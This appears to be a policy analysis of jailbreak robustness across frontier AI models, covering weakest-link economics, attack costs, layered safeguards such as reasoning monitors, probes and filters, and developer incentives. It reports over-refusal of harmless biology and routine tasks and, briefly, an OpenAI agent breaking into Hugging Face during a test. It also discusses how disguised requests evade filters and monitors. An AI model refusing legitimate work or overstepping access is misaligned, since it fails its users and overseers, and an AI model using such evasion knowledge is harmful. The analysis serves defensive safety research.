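The strongest argument for open weights comes from people who defend computer systems. In July 2026, during a test, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Gleave, closed models refused to help analyse the attack, so the investigators had to use an open-weight one. The safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker preparing one, a mistake that becomes more common as developers make safeguards stricter. Moonshot similarly argues that releasing Kimi will let more organisations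 inspect and secure their own software, including old, neglected systems.

Closed developers can give vetted defenders access to models with fewer restrictions, which Gleave thinks can solve part of the problem. Such programmes are less useful to a small organisation that hadn't applied for access before it discovered a break-in.

This argument applies much less to biology. Network defenders need to know how attacks work, but very few honest users need a downloadable model that can explain how to weaponise a pathogen, and those who do could get one through a vetted programme. Open-weight developers could therefore filter out dangerous biology with little harm to defenders, whereas removing hacking skills makes a model less useful to defenders as well as attackers.

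## What one developer's strong safeguards still achieve

Even if attackers do switch to less-protected models, and those models are good enough for what they want, the safeguards on Claude and GPT may still give the public more than a little protection. How much they give depends on how the efforts of separate companies combine, a question economists have studied for other kinds of protection since the 1980s.

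The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, asked how individual contributions combine into a public good, something that benefits everyone, whoever contributed. Economists had usually added the contributions up. Hirshleifer described weakest-link problems, in which the smallest contribution decides the result, and best-shot problems, in which only the largest counts, as when several teams look for the same cure and one success is enough.

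Another economist, Hal Varian, applied these ideas to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding* and explained them with city walls. If the strength of a single wall depends on the combined work of all its builders, it is a total-effort problem, Varian's term for the ordinary sum. If the wall is uneven and the enemy climbs over the lowest part, it is a weakest-link problem. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it is a best-shot problem. Varian notes that many systems are a mixture.

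AI safeguards also mix the weakest-link and best-shot cases. Refusals are closest to weakest-link, since an attacker needs only one model to comply. Detecting attackers is closer to best-shot, since one alert company may be enough to stop someone who has tried every company's models. The title of FAR.AI's launch post describes only refusals.

### The strict claim as a formula

Let *K* be the capability that an attack requires, *kᵢ* the capability of model *i*, and *cᵢ* the cost of jailbreaking it. If frontier AI really is only as safe as its weakest model, the price an attacker pays is

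*C*(*K*) = the lowest *cᵢ* among all reachable models with *kᵢ* ≥ *K*.

FAR.AI's rough estimates for chemical weapons show what this implies if all four models are capable enough and repairing a model brings it up to the level of Claude and GPT.

| What changes | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | $102 |
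| Claude and GPT become ten times as costly to break | $102 | $307 | over $142,000 | $102 |
| Google repairs Gemini | $102 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | $102 |
| SpaceXAI repairs Grok | over $14,200 | $307 | over $14,200 | $307 |
| Both companies make the repair | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

No safeguard that Anthropic or OpenAI could add would change the lowest price an attacker could pay, and neither would any improvement Google made to Gemini while Grok stayed as it was. Repairing Grok first raises that price by $205, and then repairing Gemini raises it by at least $13,893, so most of the gain comes from the second repair. This doesn't depend on the doubtful $14,200 figure. A rough estimate that treats screening the same way for every model is that a frugal attacker could break Claude for about $1,100. At that price, the second repair would still add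 nearly four times as much as the first.

The last repair achieves so much only because the other companies' models are already hard to break. If Claude and GPT also cost $102 to break, repairing Grok and Gemini would achieve nothing. So even under the strict claim, the best safeguards determine how high the price can rise once the other companies catch up. Gleave seems to agree. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the easiest gains now probably come from improving the least robust models, but that the best ones must keep improving too, because as models become more capable, people will work harder to break them.

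Taken literally, though, the formula implies that Anthropic could let its chemical safeguards weaken until Claude cost $102 to break, and the public would be no worse off until the other companies fixed their own. FAR.AI would surely reject that conclusion.

The formula also means that any gain is easily lost. In Varian's model, weakest-link systems become less reliable as more people join, because any newcomer may be the one who makes the least effort. Kimi K3.1 Pro joined in the autumn, and *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reports a bypass that worked in every domain FAR.AI tested. If Kimi is capable enough for a given attack, that attack is now no harder than breaking Kimi's safeguards, whatever Google and SpaceXAI have repaired since July.

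### If the best-protected model is also the most capable

The example assumed that all four models could help with the attack. Suppose instead that their useful chemical knowledge differs, with invented scores of 90 for Claude, 85 for GPT, 75 for Gemini and 70 for Grok. An attack that requires a score of 60 still costs $102. One that requires 72 costs $307, because Grok can no longer help. One that requires 80 costs over $14,200, and the weak safeguards on Grok and Gemini don't matter because neither model can help. If an attack requires 88, only Claude can help, so the public depends entirely on Anthropic's safeguards.

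Capability also matters when a weaker model is good enough to be of some use. For example, 100 attackers might each have a 10% chance of success with Claude's help and a 6% chance with Grok's. If Claude refuses them all and they all switch to Grok, the expected number of successful attacks falls from ten to six. Gleave accepts the principle, saying that even a jailbroken model that performs below its best could help an attacker if its answers are better than those from models that are easier to break.

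The US government acted on similar reasoning in June, when its order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the order barred only people who weren't US citizens, but Anthropic couldn't tell which users were. A jailbreak for Fable 5 would hardly have mattered if hackers could have got equally good help from a model that was easier to jailbreak. Officials evidently thought it did matter. They may have been wrong, but they didn't treat Anthropic's safeguards as irrelevant just because other companies had worse ones.

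It is less clear how often the best-protected model is also the most capable. In August F5 Labs ranked Claude Fable 5 first for both security and capability. But the advantage can be tiny. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), a small commercial benchmark, gives AI agents 100 deliberately vulnerable websites and services to break into. In late November Claude Opus 5 led with 22, Grok 4.6 had 21, and GPT-5.6 Sol had only 12. A hacker whom Claude refused would lose almost nothing by switching to that version of Grok, and one whom GPT refused might even gain. (A model can't break into a site if it refuses to try, so GPT's score may partly reflect its safeguards.)

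Some attacks may also require less capability than any current flagship model has. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If last year's models were already capable enough to help a novice, all four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard probably are too. Anthropic's or OpenAI's lead in capability would then offer no protection against that novice, though it might still matter against a trained biologist attempting something harder.

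### If switching is not free

Suppose switching to another model costs an attacker *s* dollars in time and trouble. Someone who starts with Claude can either break it, for more than $14,200, or switch to Grok and break that instead, for a total of $102 + *s*. The attack through Grok costs $152 if *s* is $50, and $1,102 if *s* is $1,000. If Claude were as easy to break as Grok, the attacker would pay $102 and have no need to switch. Claude's safeguards therefore add *s* to the cost of the attack, as long as switching is cheaper than breaking Claude.

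For someone typing questions into a browser, that cost is close to zero. It is higher for a criminal who has to adapt software built around one company's model, and for anyone who doesn't know which models are weak. Suppose an attacker picks models at random and spends $500 on each before moving on. With two strong and two weak models, the attacker wastes $333 on average before reaching a weak one. If Google then repairs Gemini, the average waste rises to $750 because Grok is the only weak model left. The same repair made no difference in the table above. The benefit disappears if the attacker can read a public ranking and go straight to Grok.

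Some of the effort an attacker puts into jailbreaking a well-protected model carries over to the next one. Timm and colleagues found that certain jailbreak techniques improved the success rate on both Grok and Gemini across domains, while others helped only in some cases. FAR.AI says little about how much effort it takes to switch models.

### If somebody notices

FAR.AI's prices leave out the risk of getting caught, which rises with every refused request. At the limit of what FAR.AI's test could detect, an attacker would have to screen about 333 combinations on Claude or GPT with eight requests each, or roughly 2,700 harmful requests. If each request had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting an investigation that ended the attempt, the attacker would have about a 7% chance of finishing. On Grok, where about one random combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak in some domain, 300 requests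 might be enough. With the same monitoring, the attacker would have about a 74% chance of finishing.

These probabilities are invented, and real ones would not be independent, since a company that ignored an account's first 50 alarming requests may well ignore the next 50. But the example shows that refusals and monitoring strengthen each other, because an attacker has to send more alarming requests to break a well-protected model, which gives the company more chances to notice.

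An attacker who tries several models also gives several companies a chance to notice. Suppose someone tries models from four companies, each with a 5% chance of spotting and stopping them. The overall chance of stopping them is about 19%. If one company raises its own chance to 50%, the overall chance rises to 57%, even if the other three change nothing. One vigilant developer can therefore protect people from attackers who would eventually have succeeded elsewhere. Detection is the best-shot side of the problem, and it matters more if attackers try several models, as FAR.AI assumes.

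But an attacker who goes straight to Grok never appears in Anthropic's logs, and detecting misuse has to lead to more than a closed account, as the Tumbler Ridge case showed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that noise can expose attackers, but the formula has no term for it.

Monitoring also affects how long a jailbreak lasts. Gleave compares jailbreaks to unknown flaws in ordinary software. An attacker may use one quietly for a while, but heavy use attracts attention, and a company can retrain the filters around a model much faster and more cheaply than the model itself. Suppose a chemical weapons project takes 26 weeks and the company blocks each jailbreak after two weeks. The attacker then needs 13 jailbreaks, which would cost $1,326 on Grok instead of $102, even if each new one is no harder to find. So a company with weak safeguards could raise the lowest price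 somewhat just by reacting faster.

### If some attackers give up

FAR.AI also grants that some attackers will stop. The table extends the earlier calculation, in which attackers try four models in random order, to any number of strong models. It shows the percentage of attackers who eventually get help.

| Chance that a refusal ends the attempt (*q*) | No strong models | One | Two | Three | Four |
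|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | 98 | 94 | 86 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 88 | 71 | 47 | 0 |
| 100% | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The top row is the pure weakest-link case, where strong safeguards are useless until every company has them. The bottom row is the total-effort case, where nobody tries a second model, so each company with strong safeguards stops the quarter of attackers who come to it first. In the rows between, each company's safeguards stop some attackers, and they stop more as other companies improve theirs. If OpenAI already has strong safeguards, Anthropic's stop another 17 attackers in every 100 when *q* is 50%, and about four when *q* is 10%.

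Four in 100 is a small share, and to that extent FAR.AI's argument is right. The last repair also stops the most attackers in every row except the bottom one. At a *q* of 10%, it stops 86 attackers, while the first three together stop 14.

People may also give up because an attack takes more effort than it is worth to them. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up altogether if the defender has more at stake relative to the cost of effort. The defender then needs to do only enough to keep the attacker from trying.

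An earlier repair can stop more attackers than the last one, even if it raises the price less. Suppose that 60 of 100 attackers would spend at most $200 on a chemical attack, 30 would spend up to $2,000, and ten would pay any amount. At a price of $102, all 100 get through. Repairing Grok raises the price to $307 and stops 60 of them. Repairing Gemini as well stops only another 30, though it adds far more to the price.

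Nobody has measured what real attackers would spend. If most of them are impulsive and easily put off, modest improvements at the weakest company could help a lot. If most are organised groups with a few thousand dollars, raising the price from $102 to $307 will hardly inconvenience them, and almost all the gain will come with the last repair.

### If domains differ

The least-protected model sets the level of safety separately in each domain, and in biology FAR.AI's random search found no weakly protected model among the four closed models. Anthropic's biology safeguards are therefore still useful, because none of the other three models offers an attacker an easy way around them, at least by that method. The same is true of Grok's, but a lapse at any one of the four companies would undo the protection they all provide.

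In biology, SpaceXAI repaired a weak link. FAR.AI's expert could break Grok 4.3 but not Grok 4.5. Against attackers like that expert, the update probably protected the public more than anything Anthropic or OpenAI could have added in biology at the time. The public gets the full benefit only if SpaceXAI also withdraws or repairs Grok 4.3, because attackers can choose the least-protected capable model still available.

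FAR.AI accepts that domains differ, but someone who wants to kill many people may be willing to switch methods. For that person, only the lowest price across all domains matters, and good biology safeguards may only redirect the attempt towards chemicals or explosives. That could still save many lives, because neither can spread from person to person as a pathogen can.

### When attackers combine models

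All of this assumes that an attacker uses only one model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that people can succeed at a harmful task by dividing it among several models, even when each model is safe on its own. The lowest price on a list of individual models may therefore overstate how safe everyone is. A company also can't be sure its model plays no part in an attack just because nobody has jailbroken it.

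### When the weakest-link claim holds

The claim holds fully for an attacker who can get all the necessary help from the least-protected model, knows which model that is, and keeps trying after every refusal without anyone stepping in. A terrorist unit that wants help with conventional explosives, and already has several subscriptions and a trainer who knows the jailbreaks, nearly fits this description. A criminal who buys access through a service that picks the model does too. Better safeguards on Claude would do almost nothing to stop either while a less-protected model remained available.

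FAR.AI's argument partly holds when attackers can switch models but doing so takes time, gets them worse help, or makes them more likely to be noticed. This probably describes most people who are determined enough to try a second model. FAR.AI's more careful wording, that security "greatly depends" on the weakest models, fits this group well if *q* is nearer 10% than 50%, but nobody knows whether it is.

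The claim that frontier AI is only as safe as its least-protected model is wrong for people who give up at the first refusal. It is also wrong for attacks that need abilities only the well-protected models have, but only until a less-protected model gains those abilities.

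## What it takes to bring a weak model up to the minimum

If most of the protection arrives only when the last weak model improves, it matters whether its developer can improve it. FAR.AI is sure the developer can, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology". The evidence mostly supports this view for plainly harmful requests, but it is weaker for cyberattacks. FAR.AI also did not measure how many honest users the best-protected models refuse.

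### What the Minimal Standard requires

Version 1.0 of the Minimal Standard covers CBRNE weapons and cyberattacks. It requires safeguards that prevent known or easily found jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help in those areas. This applies to jailbreaks that use any of the 67 techniques in FAR.AI's own test, alone or in combination. Timm and colleagues argue that a minimum is much easier to set than a sufficient level of protection, because a minimum only has to require defenses that several developers already use.

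A model can meet the Standard and still be unsafe, because the Standard doesn't cover adaptive attacks, any other kind of harm, or models that do damage unprompted. Timm and colleagues claim only that a model that fails lacks protection other companies have shown to be possible.

That is a sensible minimum, but a regulator or buyer would have to fill in some numbers to apply it. The requirement doesn't give a figure for "reliably", though it presumably means on 75% of requests, as in FAR.AI's test. It also doesn't specify how long someone must search before a jailbreak stops being easy to find. FAR.AI found no working jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations against Claude Fable 5, but up to three in 1,000 could still work. Out of 100 million combinations, that would be up to 300,000 jailbreaks.

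Suppose a regulator required zero successes in 1,000 random combinations. A model vulnerable to one combination in 1,000 would still pass about 37% of the time, so a developer whose model failed could ask for a new sample and might pass. A larger sample and a limit on retests would fix this, but someone has to choose the sample size and the limit.

Developers also disagree about which jailbreaks are serious. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that one company said fixing a universal jailbreak wasn't on its roadmap, while another treated the same kind of output as its top priority. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed scale might help. According to Ferreira, it would also grade a jailbreak by its scope and ease of use, much as security teams score software flaws. A regulator would still have to decide which score counts as a failure.

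The Standard's most important omission is a limit on refusing harmless requests. A model that refused everything would meet the Standard, though it could not come first on Artificial Analysis' index.

### What each layer can catch

Gleave worked on this kind of problem for a decade and mostly expected attackers to win. He now thinks defenders have the advantage, at least against people who want long, detailed help with something harmful. Such an attacker has to keep the model complying for thousands of words without triggering any layer of defense. Timm and colleagues recommend four such layers and a way of testing them.

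If a developer could have only one layer, Gleave would choose a monitor that checks the model's written reasoning along with its answers. An attacker can disguise both the request and the answer, but the model usually still works through the problem in plain language. Gleave says it is very hard to stop a jailbroken model from writing down the harmful thing it is about to do. The monitor is much less useful if the model answers without reasoning first, so the developer has to force the model to reason, which makes each answer slower and more expensive. The monitor would also stop working on models whose reasoning people can't read.

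Another layer monitors the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The usual tool is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of these numbers, using learned weights, to score how harmful the exchange looks. Probes need very little extra computation because they reuse what the model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate small model would need about 8 billion. A probe can also draw on the main model's representation of the text, including the meaning of a disguised request. But Anthropic's probe raised more false alarms on harmless science questions than its separate filters did, and an attack that changes how the model represents a request may also evade the probe.

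Input and output filters are usually separate, smaller models that read the text. They catch direct requests and familiar attacks well but may miss a disguised request that the larger model can interpret. Anthropic's original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one filter for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers exploited this separation, because an answer can look harmless without the question. Anthropic then built a single filter that checks the question and answer together as the model writes.

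A filter can be useful even when an attacker gets past it, because disguising a request can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two of the disguises that had beaten the original system. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with the other. Other attacks may do less damage to the answers, so a developer shouldn't rely on this effect.

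Developers can also train the model to rank instructions, so that users can't cancel rules set by the model's maker or by the business that built an app on it. But anyone who pays for direct access can write the instructions that normally come from the app's builder, and Kriminal's operators add their own to every request. The maker's safety rules therefore have to outrank both the builder's instructions and the user's. Long conversations are also difficult to protect, because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length and training can cover only a tiny share of them.

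Testing combined attacks shows a developer where the other defenses fail, though it doesn't block any attacks itself. Most of FAR.AI's attack techniques fail on their own, so a company that tested them one at a time could easily conclude that its model was safe. Timm and colleagues suggest turning every jailbreak that testers find into a template and running it against each later model.

### Why layers can fail together

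If two layers each miss 5% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 5% get through and the second layer adds nothing. Gleave thinks that almost any layer, done well, might catch at least 80% of attacks, but that the layers' mistakes overlap a lot. He prefers a few strong layers to many weak ones.

He is wary of probes because a model's refusals and a probe attached to it both depend on the model's activations, so one attack might defeat both. Cunningham and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the scores of the probe and a separate filter had less in common than the scores of two separate filters. Averaging the probe's scores with a filter's also stopped more attacks than averaging two filters' scores.

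Both can be right, because Gleave compares the probe with the model it is attached to, while Anthropic compared it with a separate model. Anthropic had trained its two filters on the same kind of examples, which probably gave them similar blind spots. A probe therefore seems to pair well with a separate filter, while a probe and refusal training alone would be riskier. But the result comes from stored exchanges, so it doesn't show how the pair would do against someone trying to beat both.

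Saving money can also make layers depend on each other. In the system Anthropic tested on live traffic, the probe checks everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger filter, so an attack the probe misses never reaches the filter. Anthropic reduces this risk by making the probe very sensitive. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refuses only a small part of that. OpenAI's published design for biology has the same structure. A fast filter checks whether a conversation is about biology, and a more expensive one examines it only if it is.

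### What the protection costs

Anthropic builds its filters by writing a "constitution", a list of what is harmful and what is allowed, and having a language model generate training examples from it. To cover a new threat, it changes the list and generates more examples. The 2025 system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it hard to use in a product. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that design and compared it with three newer ones. They counted an attack as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

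| Anthropic's design | Computation, compared with the original design | Serious flaws found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

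If the original design still cost 23% extra, the version with the probe would cost about 0.8% extra, which is a small expense for a company that runs a frontier model.

The other improvements are less certain. The share of traffic refused fell from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%, but a rebuilt version of the old design refused 0.073%, so most of the drop didn't come from the new design. The newest system also had the lowest rate of serious flaws, but there were so few that a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 15% of the time even if the system were no more robust than the original. The safest conclusion is that Anthropic made its protection much cheaper to run without visibly weakening it.

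Testing takes people as well as computers. Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the newest system, roughly 43 full-time weeks for one person, and none found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the paid testing programme found universal jailbreaks in the version with two filters, with automated tools and a lot of effort.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published comparable figures. Anthropic introduced its filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced its layered defenses with ChatGPT Agent that July. This timing fits the year or more of work that FAR.AI describes. Gleave advises developers to start about a year before they need the protection.

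A company that copies known methods should be faster, but Gleave points out that Anthropic and OpenAI publish their general approach and keep most of the details private. Open-source filters aren't an easy substitute, because LatchBio found that they fall short in biology.

### Harmless requests refused

A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about dangerous biology. The rate can be much higher for people who work in the field. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports results on 542 biology questions that experts sorted by risk. On 29 October, Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the questions that were harmless or close to the boundary, and it refused about 99% of the hazardous ones.

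A week later it answered 56.7% of the harmless and borderline questions and still refused almost all the hazardous ones. Many of the earlier refusals had therefore added no safety on this test, though they may have helped against jailbreaks, which the test doesn't include. Gleave's question about how sake ferments fell within a similarly wide safety margin. A developer that blocks anything resembling biology doesn't need to separate harmless questions from hazardous ones precisely, which may be one reason FAR.AI couldn't break Claude's biology safeguards.

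Filters can also block the wrong requests. In Wintermute et al.'s (2026) test, four companies' models tended to refuse routine biology tasks more often than tasks with hidden hazards. Depending on the model and the software around it, AI agents refused between 7% and 74% of the 61 routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the 46 hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the providers' filters before the agent began reasoning about the task.

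Letting the model consider the purpose of a request may work better. LatchBio found that Grok 4.6 would help neutralise a toxin but not redesign one, and that nearly all its refusals came from the model's own reasoning. In SecureBio's early November results, Grok 4.7, the successor to Grok 4.6, answered 97 to 99% of the harmless and borderline questions, which made it far more useful to biologists than Claude. But it refused only about 80% of the hazardous questions, so it also let through many more dangerous requests than Claude did.

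Some safeguards can be improved with little effect on honest users. When Google tightened Gemini 3.1 Pro's biology safeguards, SecureBio saw no change in how many harmless questions the model answered. SecureBio calls the trade-off between safety and helpfulness "real but bounded" and thinks a clearer line between dangerous and harmless knowledge would reduce it.

### Cyber work that looks the same either way

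A wide safety margin is not practical in cybersecurity, because harmful code can closely resemble legitimate code. A rootkit, which hides an intruder inside a computer, has a lot in common with a driver, which lets the operating system control a piece of hardware. Refusing everything that looks like hacking would ruin a coding product, whereas refusing every question near biology annoys a few customers.

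Even an accurate filter would do badly here because attackers are rare. Suppose one programming request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95% of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 1% of honest ones. It would block more than 100 honest requests for every malicious one it caught.

Anthropic's low computing overhead may not carry over to cyber either, because Cunningham and colleagues tested filters only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Almost all the extra computation in their newest system comes from the larger filter, which checks 5.5% of traffic. If programming made half of all traffic look suspicious enough for that filter to check, the extra computation would rise from about 0.8% to about 7%.

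A developer can spend more on checking ambiguous requests. The host of The Cognitive Revolution suggested having another large model review a suspicious request along with the account's history, and Gleave was cautiously optimistic about the idea. He expects some abuse even with special access for vetted security workers, because he thinks models should answer many requests that have both good and bad uses.

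However, FAR.AI's test doesn't require a developer to solve this problem. The specialists who reviewed its technical cyber questions largely agreed that the questions were clearly for misuse. Even a jailbreak that worked on all 36 of them would also have to work on 18 of the 36 openly malicious requests to count as universal.

Google and SpaceXAI could therefore pass in cyber just by making their models keep refusing when someone admits wanting to cause harm. This strongly supports the claim that they can meet the minimum. It is also a flaw in the test, because a jailbroken model could answer every technical question and still pass, and real attackers can leave out their motives. FAR.AI could fix this by requiring a model to pass each half separately.

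### Training to the test

Timm and colleagues suggest that developers could use FAR.AI's method to generate millions of attacks as data for improving their safeguards. A developer that did so might learn to block these 67 techniques but remain weak against others. Anthropic also had an earlier chance to learn from FAR.AI's testers, whom Cunningham and colleagues thank for attacking versions of its system.

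For a minimum standard, some training to the test is desirable, because many attackers copy techniques from public forums and a model trained to resist those techniques is safer against those attackers. But a buyer may wrongly take a pass as evidence of broader protection. Cisco found that models ranked differently when attackers kept trying over a whole conversation, and FAR.AI's fixed attacks don't cover that situation. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data, and collects new attacks through public contests. FAR.AI could similarly hold back some of its techniques and check whether a developer's improvements also work against those.

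### What Google and SpaceXAI did in biology

The best evidence that the weaker developers can improve is that both have done so in biology. SpaceXAI closed the gaps that FAR.AI found in Grok 4.3. In SecureBio's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous biology questions rose from 46% in May to 74% in July. In May, the model itself declined or deflected every question it didn't answer. By July, Google's systems were blocking nearly all of the unanswered questions before the model could respond. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, dates the second run to 2 July, the same week that FAR.AI first attacked Gemini.

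Google therefore added a working layer of protection to a model it had already released, with no measured downside for honest users, and did so in about two months rather than a year. A rise in refusals of plain questions doesn't show how well the new layer resists jailbreaks. FAR.AI's results suggest that the layer helped against them, though FAR.AI's graders were prone to miss successful attacks in biology.

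Biology may also be the easiest domain to protect. SecureBio's risk levels give developers a fairly clear line between high-school biology and weaponising anthrax. In chemistry, Gleave notes, international conventions list the weapons themselves, but the sensitive knowledge is about manufacturing, which has many ordinary uses. Explosives have industrial uses too. The kind of filter that works well for pathogens might block a lot of legitimate work if applied to chemistry.

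That excuse would be stronger if the companies had tried and failed. But neither company's systems blocked any of FAR.AI's plain requests about explosives, while Anthropic's blocked them all. Most likely, both companies put biology first and hadn't yet built the same protection for explosives. So FAR.AI is probably right that they could meet its minimum, at least for openly harmful requests.

They would also have to maintain it. SecureBio found that Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of hazardous biology questions in early October but only about 80% a month later, because SpaceXAI's systems were blocking fewer of them.

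## Why developers differ and what they can agree among themselves

If Google and SpaceXAI could meet FAR.AI's minimum with defenses that their competitors already use, it is odd that they hadn't done so by July. Anka Reuel, a Stanford computer scientist who specializes in AI policy, made a similar point when FAR.AI published its results. Some companies clearly know how to stop at least these attacks, so why don't others? Probably because a company pays for all of its safeguards but would suffer only a small part of the harm they prevent, and because its safety staff have other work to do.

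### Who pays and who benefits

Running good filters costs little, at least for Anthropic. The greater burdens are finding skilled people to build and test the safeguards, and annoying customers when a model refuses harmless questions. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that these mistaken refusals hold back the release of safeguards, and that many safeguard teams are short of resources. He suspects that chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons were never their top priority. Even with AI-generated training data, a company may need chemists to separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones.

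SpaceXAI's own documents partly support this explanation. In a safety framework from last December, xAI (2025), as the company was then called, described filters that checked conversations for particular steps in making biological and chemical weapons. For cyberattacks it relied on its "basic refusal policy", which meant training and instructing the model to decline openly criminal requests. It explained that outside tests had found its models less capable than a professional hacker. It judged the radiological and nuclear risk acceptable.

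FAR.AI's July results fit this pattern, since SpaceXAI's systems blocked most plain requests about biology but none about cyberattacks. At least some of Grok's weaknesses therefore seem to reflect decisions about what to protect, as FAR.AI argues.

By then the company had changed its mind about cyberattacks. In the framework it put into effect on 30 June, xAI (2026) describes frontier models as already able to give attackers "meaningful uplift", and lists moderation filters and monitoring among its defenses. Perhaps FAR.AI's requests didn't trigger those filters, or the monitoring happens after the model has answered, so an outside tester can't see it. If neither is the case, SpaceXAI had recognised the danger in its framework before it changed the product.

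A small calculation shows how far a company's interests can differ from the public's. In the earlier example, attackers try four models in random order, with a 10% chance of giving up after each refusal. Suppose there are 100 attackers a year, and each one who gets help does $10 million of damage on average and costs the company whose model helped $300,000 in lawsuits and lost business. Suppose also that strong safeguards cost a company $20 million a year.

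| Other companies with strong safeguards | Attacks prevented if this company adds them | Public's gain | Attacks through this company's model if it doesn't | Company's gain from adding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | $25 million | 25 | $7.5 million |
| One | 4 | $40 million | 32.5 | $9.8 million |
| Two | 7.5 | $75 million | 46.8 | $14 million |
| Three | 86 | $860 million | 86 | $25.8 million |

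The public gains more than $20 million in every row. The company gains that much only if it is the last one with weak safeguards, because every persistent attacker then ends up using its model and the company takes all the blame.

In July two of the four companies had strong safeguards. In the example, neither of the other two would add them alone, because each would spend $20 million to save $14 million. They wouldn't gain by agreeing to add them together either, since each would still spend more than it saved, although the public would be $935 million better off. But if one of them did add them, the other's losses would rise to $25.8 million, and it would want to follow.

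So a voluntary agreement may not appeal to the companies whose participation matters most. In the example, each attack costs them $300,000, and both would be willing to act if it cost them more than about $428,000. Public embarrassment, lawsuits or customers who care about security could raise the cost that far. The amounts are invented. A real company may never learn that its model helped an attacker, which further weakens its incentive.

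Anthropic and OpenAI built strong safeguards without waiting for other developers, so the money they might lose through attacks can't be their only motive. Some of their staff and managers presumably care about preventing harm for its own sake. A company with a very capable model also has more to lose from a jailbreak, as Anthropic found when the US government's order kept Claude Fable 5 off the market in June. Both companies have also let outsiders find flaws in their safeguards. In 2025 FAR.AI found critical vulnerabilities in those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes how FAR.AI worked with the two companies to reduce the risks.

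### What the companies said

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, said the leaderboard was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He added that Google tests for severe misuse and uses several layers of protection. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman credited the company's result to "sustained investment". OpenAI and SpaceXAI didn't respond to a journalist's request for comment.

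Shah is right that FAR.AI didn't measure severity, but that doesn't explain why the same attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Gemini and none on Claude or GPT.

Companies disagree about how severe flaws are, and not only when a bad result gives them a reason to. In Gleave's example, a flaw that was urgent at one company was not on another's roadmap. He also said that each company treats as urgent some problems that the other considers minor, so the example does not necessarily mean that some companies are careful and others careless. He would like developers to publish the rules they use to rate jailbreaks. Outsiders could then see where the companies already agree and argue about the rest.

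Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks a grim incident of biological, cyber or chemical misuse may happen soon, and said that AI researchers broadly expect one to be "probably months rather than years away". If a major incident happens in the near or medium term, he expects that it will almost certainly involve a system without state-of-the-art safeguards.

That is a reasonable guess about attackers who look for the easiest model, but "almost certainly" seems too strong. GAO's investigators got attack plans from all four companies' products in the spring, and some attackers may choose a well-protected model because it is better at the work. If Casper is right, though, a company with weak safeguards is taking a larger commercial risk than its past losses suggest.

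### When weak rivals become a reason to do less

FAR.AI uses the weakest-link argument to urge companies with weaker safeguards to improve them, but companies with stronger safeguards could take it as a reason to relax theirs. If anyone who finds a $58 jailbreak can get help from Grok, a manager at OpenAI might ask why ChatGPT should annoy honest customers by refusing similar requests.

The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area where another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also announce the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a level "more protective than the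 other AI developer". In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a new model's safeguards are good enough. The duty to announce an adjustment doesn't seem to apply to these ordinary decisions, so they are less visible.

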